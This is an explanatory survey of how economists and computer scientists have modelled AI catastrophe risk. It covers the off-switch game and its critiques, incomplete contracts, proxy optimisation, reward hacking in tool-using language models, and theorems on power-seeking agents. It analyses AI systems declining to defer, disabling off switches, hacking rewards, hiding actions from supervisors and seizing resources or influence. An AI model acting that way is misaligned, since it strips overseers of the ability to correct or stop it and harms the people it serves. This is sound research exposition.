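# How economists and computer scientists have modelled the risk of AI catastrophe

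## Two sets of tools, before 2015

Economists and computer scientists have both written mathematical models of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They mostly model different things. Computer scientists try to explain why an AI system would act against people. In economists' terms, they want this behaviour to be endogenous, or determined inside the model. Their usual explanation involves misalignment, a difference between what the system pursues and what the people it acts for want. Economists mostly start from a probability of disaster that is exogenous, or fixed from outside the model, and work out how much of that risk to accept and what to spend on lowering it.

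Most of these models date from after 2015. Their ingredients are older.

### The economists' ingredients

Economists represent how well off a person is by a utility function u(c), where c is consumption, roughly what the person spends in a year. Extra money matters less to the rich than to the poor, so the function flattens as c grows. In the usual form, constant relative risk aversion, a single number γ sets how fast it flattens. As Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, writes it:

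u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Jones, a Stanford economist, sets the utility of death at zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c, and utility can't rise above ū. Much of what economists later concluded about AI depends on this ceiling. Jones sets today's average American consumption at 1 and calibrates ū to 7, meaning he chooses it to fit data on how people value their lives. An average American then has a utility of 6, and infinite wealth would raise it only to 7.

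Economists usually give less weight to benefits that come later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit worth a dollar next year counts as about 95 cents now. Over centuries the effect becomes extreme. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the politician and economist Andrew Leigh notes that at 5%, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. He doubts that many people would accept this.

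The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If δ is constant, the probability of surviving T years is exp(−δT). At 1% a year, this is about 90% after ten years, 67% after forty and 37% after a hundred. (The risk over forty years is 33% rather than 40% because each year's 1% applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.) A constant hazard has the same mathematical effect as discounting. An economist multiplies welfare t years away by exp(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate, and again by exp(−δt), the probability that people are still alive to enjoy it. Someone who cares equally about every generation (ρ = 0) therefore still discounts future welfare at the rate δ.

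To weigh deaths against money, economists use the value of a statistical life. If each of a thousand people would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the worth of any particular person's life. Jones uses it for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Average annual consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, which is the 6 in the paragraph on utility.

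An externality is a cost or benefit to others that the person deciding does not count. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country with 4% of the world's people, counting only its own $4 billion share of the benefit, will hope that somebody else pays. Leigh applies this to human survival, where any precaution also benefits other countries and people not yet born, who cannot help pay for it.

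A principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) and cannot fully observe or specify what the agent does. For example, a shop owner pays a manager a share of each month's sales. An hour of selling brings in $100. An hour of training staff would eventually be worth $150 to the owner, but it adds nothing to this month's sales. The manager therefore spends all ten spare hours selling, and the owner gets $1,000 of value instead of the $1,500 available. Sales are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants.

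Finally, an equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant could gain by changing only their own choice. Suppose two firms can each develop a product carefully or fast. If both take care, each earns 3. If both hurry, each earns 1. If only one hurries, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 0. The only equilibrium is for both to hurry, even though both would earn more if both took care.

### The computer scientists' ingredients

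Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each state. "Agent" implies less here than in economics and refers only to whatever chooses the actions. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state.

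An optimal policy earns the most reward in total, after shrinking later rewards by a discount factor d between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 counts as d if it comes one step later, d² if it comes two steps later, and so on. An economist's 5% discount rate corresponds to a d of about 0.95. (Papers on reinforcement learning, among them Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, usually write γ for the discount factor. Here γ always means risk aversion.)

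An agent starts in a hallway. If it goes left, it enters a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step and that it can never leave. If it goes right, it first crosses a corridor that gives no reward, then reaches a room that gives a reward of 2 at every step. With a discount factor of d, the total discounted reward is d/(1−d) for going left and 2d²/(1−d) for going right, so going right is optimal whenever d is above one half. At d = 0.9, the totals are 9 for left and 16.2 for right. At d = 0.4, they are about 0.67 and 0.53, so going left is optimal.

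Suppose the useful work is in the right-hand room, but the designer forgets to put a reward there. The optimal policy then goes left at every value of d, however much people wanted the work done. Several later arguments about misalignment start from the fact that people's wishes affect the optimal policy only if someone writes them into the reward. Turner and colleagues call a state like the room with no exit terminal, and it is the natural way to represent an agent that someone has shut down.

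### What economists had said about catastrophe

Leigh complains that economists have largely neglected human extinction. The early work covered asteroids, pathogens, physics experiments and, above all, the climate.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, wanted to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that could end civilisation, even where the probabilities were guesses. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a long review of the book, lays out the arithmetic. Posner valued the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion, by doubling 6 billion deaths to account for future lives and counting each at $50,000. He then divided what society spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss it would cause, to find the annual probability that would justify the spending. Society spent about $4 million a year on asteroids, which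 implied a probability of the order of 1 in 100 million, close to actual estimates for an asteroid large enough to kill everyone.

The $50,000 is odd because Posner accepted the usual value of a few million dollars per life but cut it a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Parson finds none of the reasons for the cut persuasive. The cut also makes extinction count as a smaller loss than a lesser disaster. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner went back to $2 million per life and got a loss of $3 quadrillion, five times his figure for extinction. Parson's more basic objection is that the method ignores how much the spending would reduce the risk. If no measure can lower a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the disaster.

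The results also depended heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe. Posner considered a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that had a remote theoretical possibility of setting off a reaction that would destroy the Earth. Without that risk, and using Posner's higher guess at the scientific benefits, the collider's benefits exceeded its costs by $400 million. A 1-in-10-million annual chance of annihilation added a cost of $500 million, so the project failed the cost-benefit test. Parson points out that a rival team's upper bound of 1 in 500 million reduces the cost of the risk to $10 million, and the collider passes again. Jones lists Posner among the early writers who raised serious concerns about AI, but Parson says the book set superintelligent machines aside as a threat that needed decades of further science.

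Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought the unknown probabilities were the central problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) began with admittedly crude guesses that, if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, the world had a 5% chance of eventually warming by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nobody can know such figures well, because there are so few observations of extreme events. Weitzman argued that this ignorance itself makes the distribution of outcomes fat-tailed, meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes become more extreme.

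If consumption growth follows a bell curve of known width, ruinous losses are so improbable that they barely affect a cost-benefit calculation. But if an economist has to estimate the width from finite data, averaging over the possible widths turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The probability of a loss, measured as the fall in the logarithm of consumption, then shrinks only as a power of its size. The value a risk-averse person places on an extra unit of consumption rises much faster. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of γ = 2, going from a loss of 10 to a loss of 20 makes an extra unit about 485 million times as valuable. If the probability falls with the tenth power of the loss, it drops by a factor of only 1,024. Because the value rises faster than the probability falls for any finite amount of data, the sacrifice worth making today for one guaranteed unit of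 future consumption comes out infinite.

An infinite answer is useless, so Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption, based on something like the value of a statistical life but for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. If it is 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1%. Under what Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", the amount worth sacrificing grows without limit as the value of civilisation does, for any given amount of data. The result can then depend mostly on the value of civilisation, which nobody knows.

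William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but concluded that these conditions fail in a wide range of uncertain situations. Weitzman had already conceded that cutting off the tail or capping the loss removes the infinity, but the finite answer then depends on the cutoff or cap chosen. Later models of growth with extinction mostly avoid this dispute by giving death a utility of zero and treating the hazard rate as known. This makes the models tractable but assumes away the ignorance that worried Weitzman.

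Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck took up a different difficulty, that a society faces several possible catastrophes at once. In an example from *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015), two disasters are certain to strike at a future date unless someone prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. With γ = 2, people would pay up to 40% to prevent either disaster if the other remained, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. Yet preventing both is worse than preventing only one. Welfare is −5 if society prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both. (With γ = 2 and no constant added, utility is always negative, so the number nearest zero is best.) The first project leaves people poorer, and giving up another 35% of what remains then hurts them more than the second disaster would.

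In Martin and Pindyck's full model, catastrophes arrive at random but at a known average rate. Each one destroys part of consumption, but society survives. Writers on AI needed a theory of motive, but none of these economists did, because asteroids and warming oceans have no goals.

### What writers on AI had said

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it, but he did not say why it might not be docile.

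Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, drew on economics in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), a paper for a March 2008 conference. He argued that a system able to improve itself would come to represent its goals as a utility function and to act more and more like a rational economic agent. Almost any such agent would protect its utility function from modification, since a changed function would lead it to work for something else. It would also protect itself from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and argued that even a system with a harmless goal would have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

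Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For example, a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi. He then added the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked calling them "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge. For example, nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, though they do it because it serves their other purposes.

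Giving an agent a modest goal does not obviously make it safer. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Having made them, it can keep checking the count to become more confident that it is right, and gather resources for further checks as long as this sacrifices nothing else it cares about. The argument depends on that last condition, and Bostrom added other qualifications. An agent might rewrite its own goals so that partners would trust it to keep a bargain, and one that arrived late among powerful rivals might find nothing left to acquire. He still warned that an agent that cooperates with people only because cooperation serves its goal will stop as soon as it expects to do better by destroying them.

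These arguments were all verbal. Omohundro wrote of "almost all systems" and Bostrom of "a wide range of final goals", but neither gave a way of counting systems or goals. One way is to take a Markov decision process, fix the states and actions, vary the reward function, and find the share of reward functions for which the optimal policy avoids being shut down. In 2015, researchers began trying to turn the verbal claims into theorems.

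## AI as an agent with the wrong incentives, from 2016

Some of these researchers counted reward functions. Others borrowed the principal-agent problem from economics, treating the designer of an AI system as the principal and the system as the agent. In the economic version, a human employee has their own aims, and the employer must give them an incentive to do something else. In the computer scientists' models, the agent has only the aims its designers give it, and conflict arises because the designers describe what they want incompletely or wrongly.

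### Effort follows measurement

The shop manager who neglects training because the bonus depends only on sales illustrates a result of the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991). Their own example was a teacher, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) retell it for AI researchers in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Suppose the teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and does not mind how those hours are divided between test practice and creative problem-solving. The school can ask for a sensible mix. If it adds even a small bonus for test scores, each hour of problem-solving costs the teacher money, so the teacher spends all 40 hours on test practice. The school may do better to pay no bonus, even though test scores are easy to measure.

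The second borrowing was the theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are far from complete. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for peas that arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps because people can't foresee everything, because drafting takes time and money, and because a court can't always verify what happened. Somebody then has to decide what to do in the cases the contract doesn't cover. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) argued that the right to decide should go to the party whose choices in those cases matter most to the joint profit. Sometimes the best solution is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences.

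### The off-switch game

Omohundro had argued that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once without asking the person, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or announce the action and wait, in which case the person either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0).

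If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

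0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This beats acting only if e is below 0.4.

The 0.4 is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, and the two match because the stakes are equal on both sides. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p, so the robot defers only to people who err less often than it expects to err itself. A robot that is 99% sure will defer only if e is below 1%. A robot that is certain gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by waiting, so it gains nothing by deferring even to someone who never errs.

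Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw that people err, and gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody should show the toddler a big red off switch. They also worked out a case where the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

Δ = σ² × (how strongly the person's choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

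The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain. The first term also shows why the robot must regard the person as a source of information. If it expects the person to press the switch at random, the person's response to U is zero and the robot cannot do better by waiting.

In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justified made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose among. Designers therefore have a reason not to simply make robots very unsure of themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness in the model, which is that the robot can learn about U only from the person at the switch. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any belief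 and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The extension removed some unrealistic assumptions about bell curves but gave no new reason to expect deference.

### Why the robot might not wait

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their argument to a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, a version of which I. J. Good proved in 1967. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth challenged the argument by pointing out that Good's proof requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally refuse information, because the information could mislead it. An agent that doubts its own updating may also rationally refuse, and such doubt would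 be reasonable, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

Neth's other objection does not depend on the agent being unusual. In one example, a robot is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, and thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking an owner who always answers correctly is worth 40.5, only 0.5 more, because there is a 90% chance of a yes and the booking is then worth 45 on average. But the owner might mumble, lie, or not know what they want. If the answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the robot does better to book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

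A robot that was free to ignore its owner's answer would never lose by asking. But with an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever the owner said. Good's theorem therefore gives the robot a reason to listen to the owner, but not to defer.

This isn't obviously bad. If the robot's beliefs about its owner are accurate, the owner is better off on average when the robot doesn't ask. The danger comes from inaccurate beliefs. The off-switch game appealed partly because designers would not have to write down the right reward function, since the robot would defer and learn. Neth replies that designers would instead have to give the robot the right starting beliefs, which is presumably just as hard.

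The size of the possible loss matters too. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth −0.1, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 19.9e. The robot should now wait even for someone who is wrong nearly half the time. So a robot that takes a possible disaster seriously will defer to quite poor judges, which partly answers Neth. But its beliefs must include the disaster, and designers are most likely to leave out those they haven't thought of.

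The error rate e also includes mistakes made from ignorance. A person who can't follow what a very capable system is proposing will judge the proposal badly, while the system may be right more often than a weaker one. Both effects weaken the system's reason to wait for the person's decision. Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove an AI safe faces a dilemma, because the strong assumptions about the agent that allow interesting proofs may not fit real systems, and little can be proved from weaker assumptions that fit more of them.

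### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared a reward function to an employment contract and called misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons that lawyers leave gaps in contracts. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score well by circling around the targets without finishing the race.

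Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also considered a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function has no term for vases. A person whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, because they would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed if they broke it. In effect, the law and shared custom would add the missing term to the contract. They conjectured that any robust solution to alignment would require AI systems to consult such outside norms. A fixed rule against breaking things would be inadequate, since the boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

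This is a research agenda and proves nothing. It also assumes too much similarity between an employee and a robot. An employee knows the custom and has something to lose by ignoring it, but a robot could read the custom correctly and still have nothing to lose. The suggestion of "selling the firm" to an AI has a problem too. Under this proposal, a system that tags photographs could also earn rewards for the size of the social network, its advertising revenue and its publicity. Those rewards might discourage some offensive mistakes, but each is based on another proxy.

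Holmström and Milgrom's lesson applies more easily to AI. Designers can reward a self-driving car for speed, but they will struggle to reward it for being considerate to other drivers. They may have to weaken the reward for speed so that the car still responds to the unreliable reward for courtesy.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) showed that an agent has less reason to gather information if a well-informed boss is likely to overrule it, so the boss may gain by staying uninformed. But in the off-switch game, an uninformed person has a high error rate, so the robot has little reason to defer to them.

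In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) notes that among people, conflicting aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If both sides know everything relevant, a contract can in theory get a selfish employee to act in the employer's interest. If one side knows less, problems can arise even when both want the same outcome. With AI, a badly specified objective is enough to cause a problem. LaCroix adds that "the principal" is usually several parties, including the developer, the users and people who never chose to use the system, and that their interests can conflict. The off-switch game cannot represent these conflicts because it has only one person at the switch.

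### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a theorem about incomplete rewards in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot keeps increasing the proxy indefinitely, as far as resources allow.

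If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still give up a little of it to gain more of something in the proxy. This alone might do no great harm. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, under two conditions, optimising the proxy eventually drives utility below any chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the robot goes about it. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level of utility. This typically holds when extra units of an attribute add less and less utility for the resources they use. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

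Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the two measured attributes, revenue and engagement, start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each. No attribute can fall below 0, and the system raises the measured ones together. Utility starts at 16 and rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. Up to that point, an observer would see both the proxy and true utility improve. But the system can still raise the proxy, so it continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are 0. Utility is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

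The fall from 16 to 14.1 is not a catastrophe, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The theorem yields catastrophic losses only if something people forgot to mention can become catastrophically bad, which is easier to believe of human survival than of content diversity. The theorem also assumes that the robot can keep trading one attribute for another until it has fully optimised the proxy. Neither assumption is absurd for a very capable system, but the theorem does not prove that any real system satisfies them.

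One remedy in the model is to forbid the robot to change anything the proxy omits. This works in theory, but nobody knows how to enforce it for a long and partly unknown list of attributes. Another is to keep revising the proxy. In the example, a unit of resources initially yields seven times as much utility when spent on revenue as when spent on diversity, so optimizing the proxy helps at first. The person should stop the system, or change the proxy, when all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeated revision gives steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it. Combining revision with the first remedy leads to the best possible state.

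If the robot may be wasteful, it could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only way to be sure of avoiding a loss is to switch it off at once. Every remedy based on revision requires that the person can still change the proxy or stop the robot, so the off-switch problem arises again.

### Would smarter agents be worse?

Before this theorem appeared, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had described informally how the same thing might happen to a whole society. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he argued that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. As such systems spread, companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints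 while giving people a false sense of security. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In the second half of Christiano's account, training also produces systems that seek influence for its own sake, because such systems tend to score well on many tests. They behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. Eventually some shock might cause many of them to fail together, and people would not be able to recover.

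Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this contradicted what economists know about agents. An agent whose principal can't see everything may earn an "agency rent", a payment beyond what it would take to hire them if the principal could see everything. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, found it plausible that principals' losses from agency problems grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI systems produce twice as much, people might lose twice as much to these problems and still come out ahead. Christiano's argument seemed to require losses to grow so much faster than the value of the work that people ended up worse off.

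Economists had found many things that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence was not among them. Hanson observed that the usual models already assume perfectly rational agents and typically find modest losses. He imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with smarter ones.

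This is a serious objection to the idea that intelligence in an agent is dangerous in itself, but it relies heavily on what "perfectly rational" means in these models. The economist lists the actions available to the agent, and the agent picks the best one for itself. It never discovers an action that the principal had not imagined. Losses are limited partly because the principal, who also knows the list, can decline to hire anybody, so she never expects to end up worse off than without an agent. Similarly, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person is sure to lose nothing if they can switch the robot off at once, but may lose without limit if they can't. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will keep the ability to refuse an agent or switch it off.

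Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, replied that human agents betray their principals when they can get away with it, and that courts, employers or rivals usually stop them. The child monarch's advisers, for example, have to reckon with other adults about as clever as they are. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, argued that Hanson was assuming such institutions could also restrain powerful AI systems.

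Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature and consulted economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They found that the literature hardly ever considers agents more intelligent than their principals, and that small changes in assumptions change its results. A few models do let the principal be unaware of some of the agent's options, but the economists they consulted said that the conclusions of such models follow almost immediately from the assumptions.

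They also asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents, and he said it did not. AI systems might earn ordinary rents, accumulate wealth and influence, and later use them in ways unrelated to the original contract. Suppose AI systems control 1% of wealth, and their holdings grow at 10% a year while everyone else's grow at 3%. After about 70 years they will control half of all wealth, although nobody has suffered an unusually large agency loss in any one year. Hanson had mentioned this possibility as a well-known concern distinct from Christiano's, but after Christiano's clarification the two look much closer. Agency theory gives no reason to expect these particular growth rates, however, which would have to come from a model of the whole economy.

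Hanson replied in the comments on the review that he had only placed the burden of proof on those who think AI is radically different. He said that every theory makes assumptions critics can call unrealistic, and that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do. He argued that economists would have had good reason to add this unawareness to their models if models without it explained real workplaces badly. Another commenter noted that the review's main finding was that something was missing from the literature, and that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched for it.

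Hanson's case is strong for AI systems that people can still supervise and dismiss, which are close to the agents economists have studied. It is much weaker for systems that can act in ways their principals don't imagine and can't undo. Carlier and Davidson's review found little evidence either way about such systems, so it removes an objection to Christiano's story but does not show that the story is likely.

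### Reward hacking and contracts in 2026

By 2026, the agents in question were language models that could use tools. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning to them. Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluation without doing what its designers wanted. In the model, work has N qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all N. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation, as opposed to the principal's real aims, drives its behaviour. If w is the true importance of a quality and r is its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the importance were

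λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the quality, and (1 − λ)w if it does not

Suppose two qualities are equally important, but the evaluation covers only one. Let w and r be 1, let λ be 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then acts as if the weights were 1 and 0.5. It spends 80 of its 100 units of effort on the measured quality and 20 on the other, while the principal would want 50 on each. The total quality is 13.4 instead of 14.1, a loss of about 5%.

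The ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight shows where to expect trouble before anyone deploys the system. It predicts flattery if human raters reward pleasant answers more than they should, and padding if they favour long ones. These predictions are useful, but to make them designers first have to estimate what they really care about, which was the original difficulty.

Wang and Huang then argue that tools make matters worse "without bound". Each tool adds a quality to check, and each pair of tools may add another. If every pair counts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. Developers who check five qualities per tool will cover 50 of the 55 with 10 tools, but only 500 of the 5,050, or about 10%, with 100 tools. Coverage falls towards zero as tools are added unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

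That part of the argument is sound, given the assumptions, but the proof does not establish that low coverage leads to ever greater distortion. In the example above, with λ and the weights unchanged, covering one quality in 100 instead of one in two reduces the loss from 5% to about 0.5%. The agent neglects nearly everything equally, so its effort is spread almost as it should be. If the designers instead weight that single measured quality a hundred times as heavily, the loss is about 80%. The loss depends on how strongly the designers reward the few qualities they can measure. It cannot exceed the total value of the work, because no quality in the model can fall below zero. Overlapping skills would reduce the loss further, because effort on a measured quality would also improve some unmeasured ones.

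Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of ability, an agent will gain more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing it better. Past that point, a more capable agent could leave the principal worse off, which is the pattern Hanson could not find in the economic literature. They have only a partial proof, and they assume that the evaluation never covers more as the agent improves. That assumption may fail if developers also use better AI to improve their evaluations.

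Other recent work looks for better contracts. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) study language models that receive a reward but are penalised for straying from their original behaviour. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses these values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%, and the user's average utility is 1.23. With exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69% and average utility to 1.69. As with the teacher's salary, the best incentive differs from the true value of the work. But the designer must know the true value to exaggerate it correctly, and must cap the rewards because very large ones encourage reward hacking.

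*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent with mistaken beliefs about how its actions affect the world. The principal offers contracts, watches how the agent responds, and gradually works out which of several possible beliefs the agent holds. In simulations of small Markov decision processes where the agent's beliefs were known, the principal had to promise more to a mistaken agent but ended up better off, because the agent overestimated what it would receive. In this model the principal understands the world better than the agent does, whereas Christiano worried about a catastrophe in which the agent understands it better.

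*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. A supervising model sees only part of what its subordinates read and do, so they can hide information and actions from it. The paper recommends the economists' usual remedies, including closer monitoring, tests that separate reliable agents from unreliable ones, and pay that depends on results. It illustrates the last with a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. A $100 bonus for finding gold raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants money. It wouldn't motivate an agent that wants something its principal can't offer, and the contract models don't explain what such an agent would want. Turner approaches that question with theorems about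 what optimal agents do across a wide range of reward functions.

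## Proving that optimal agents seek power, 2015 to 2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, produced the first theorems about the self-protection and resource-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom had described. The institute announced them in a short notice, *New paper* (2015), and Benson-Tilsen and Soares gave the proofs in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

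### Regions and resources

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent splits its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. An action changes the state of its region and may use up resources or produce new ones. Technology counts as a resource because it makes further actions possible. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the plan that maximises the sum of these values.

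An agent is indifferent to a region if its utility is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had in mind the region where people live. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which every optimal plan extracts something from such a region, which some critics expected a powerful AI to leave alone. First, the agent must be able to do something in the region that returns at least as many resources as it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy that went into making it. Second, the resources gained must let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

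Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If it is indifferent to the region, it takes the resources. If it cares slightly, so that the best and worst states of the region differ by 20 in its utility, it still takes them, because it gains 30 elsewhere and loses at most 20 in the region. If they differ by 40, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes the resources.

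In the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a region of ten bits that the agent doesn't care about, and the rest of the universe is ten 0s. The agent can burn five of its own bits and turn the other five into 1s without touching the people's region, but it gets ten 1s if it burns all ten of the people's bits instead.

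Giving the agent some concern for the people's region doesn't necessarily help them. If it values 1s there too, it will burn each bit in the region or set it to 1, with at most one exception. People who wanted an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s still lose it.

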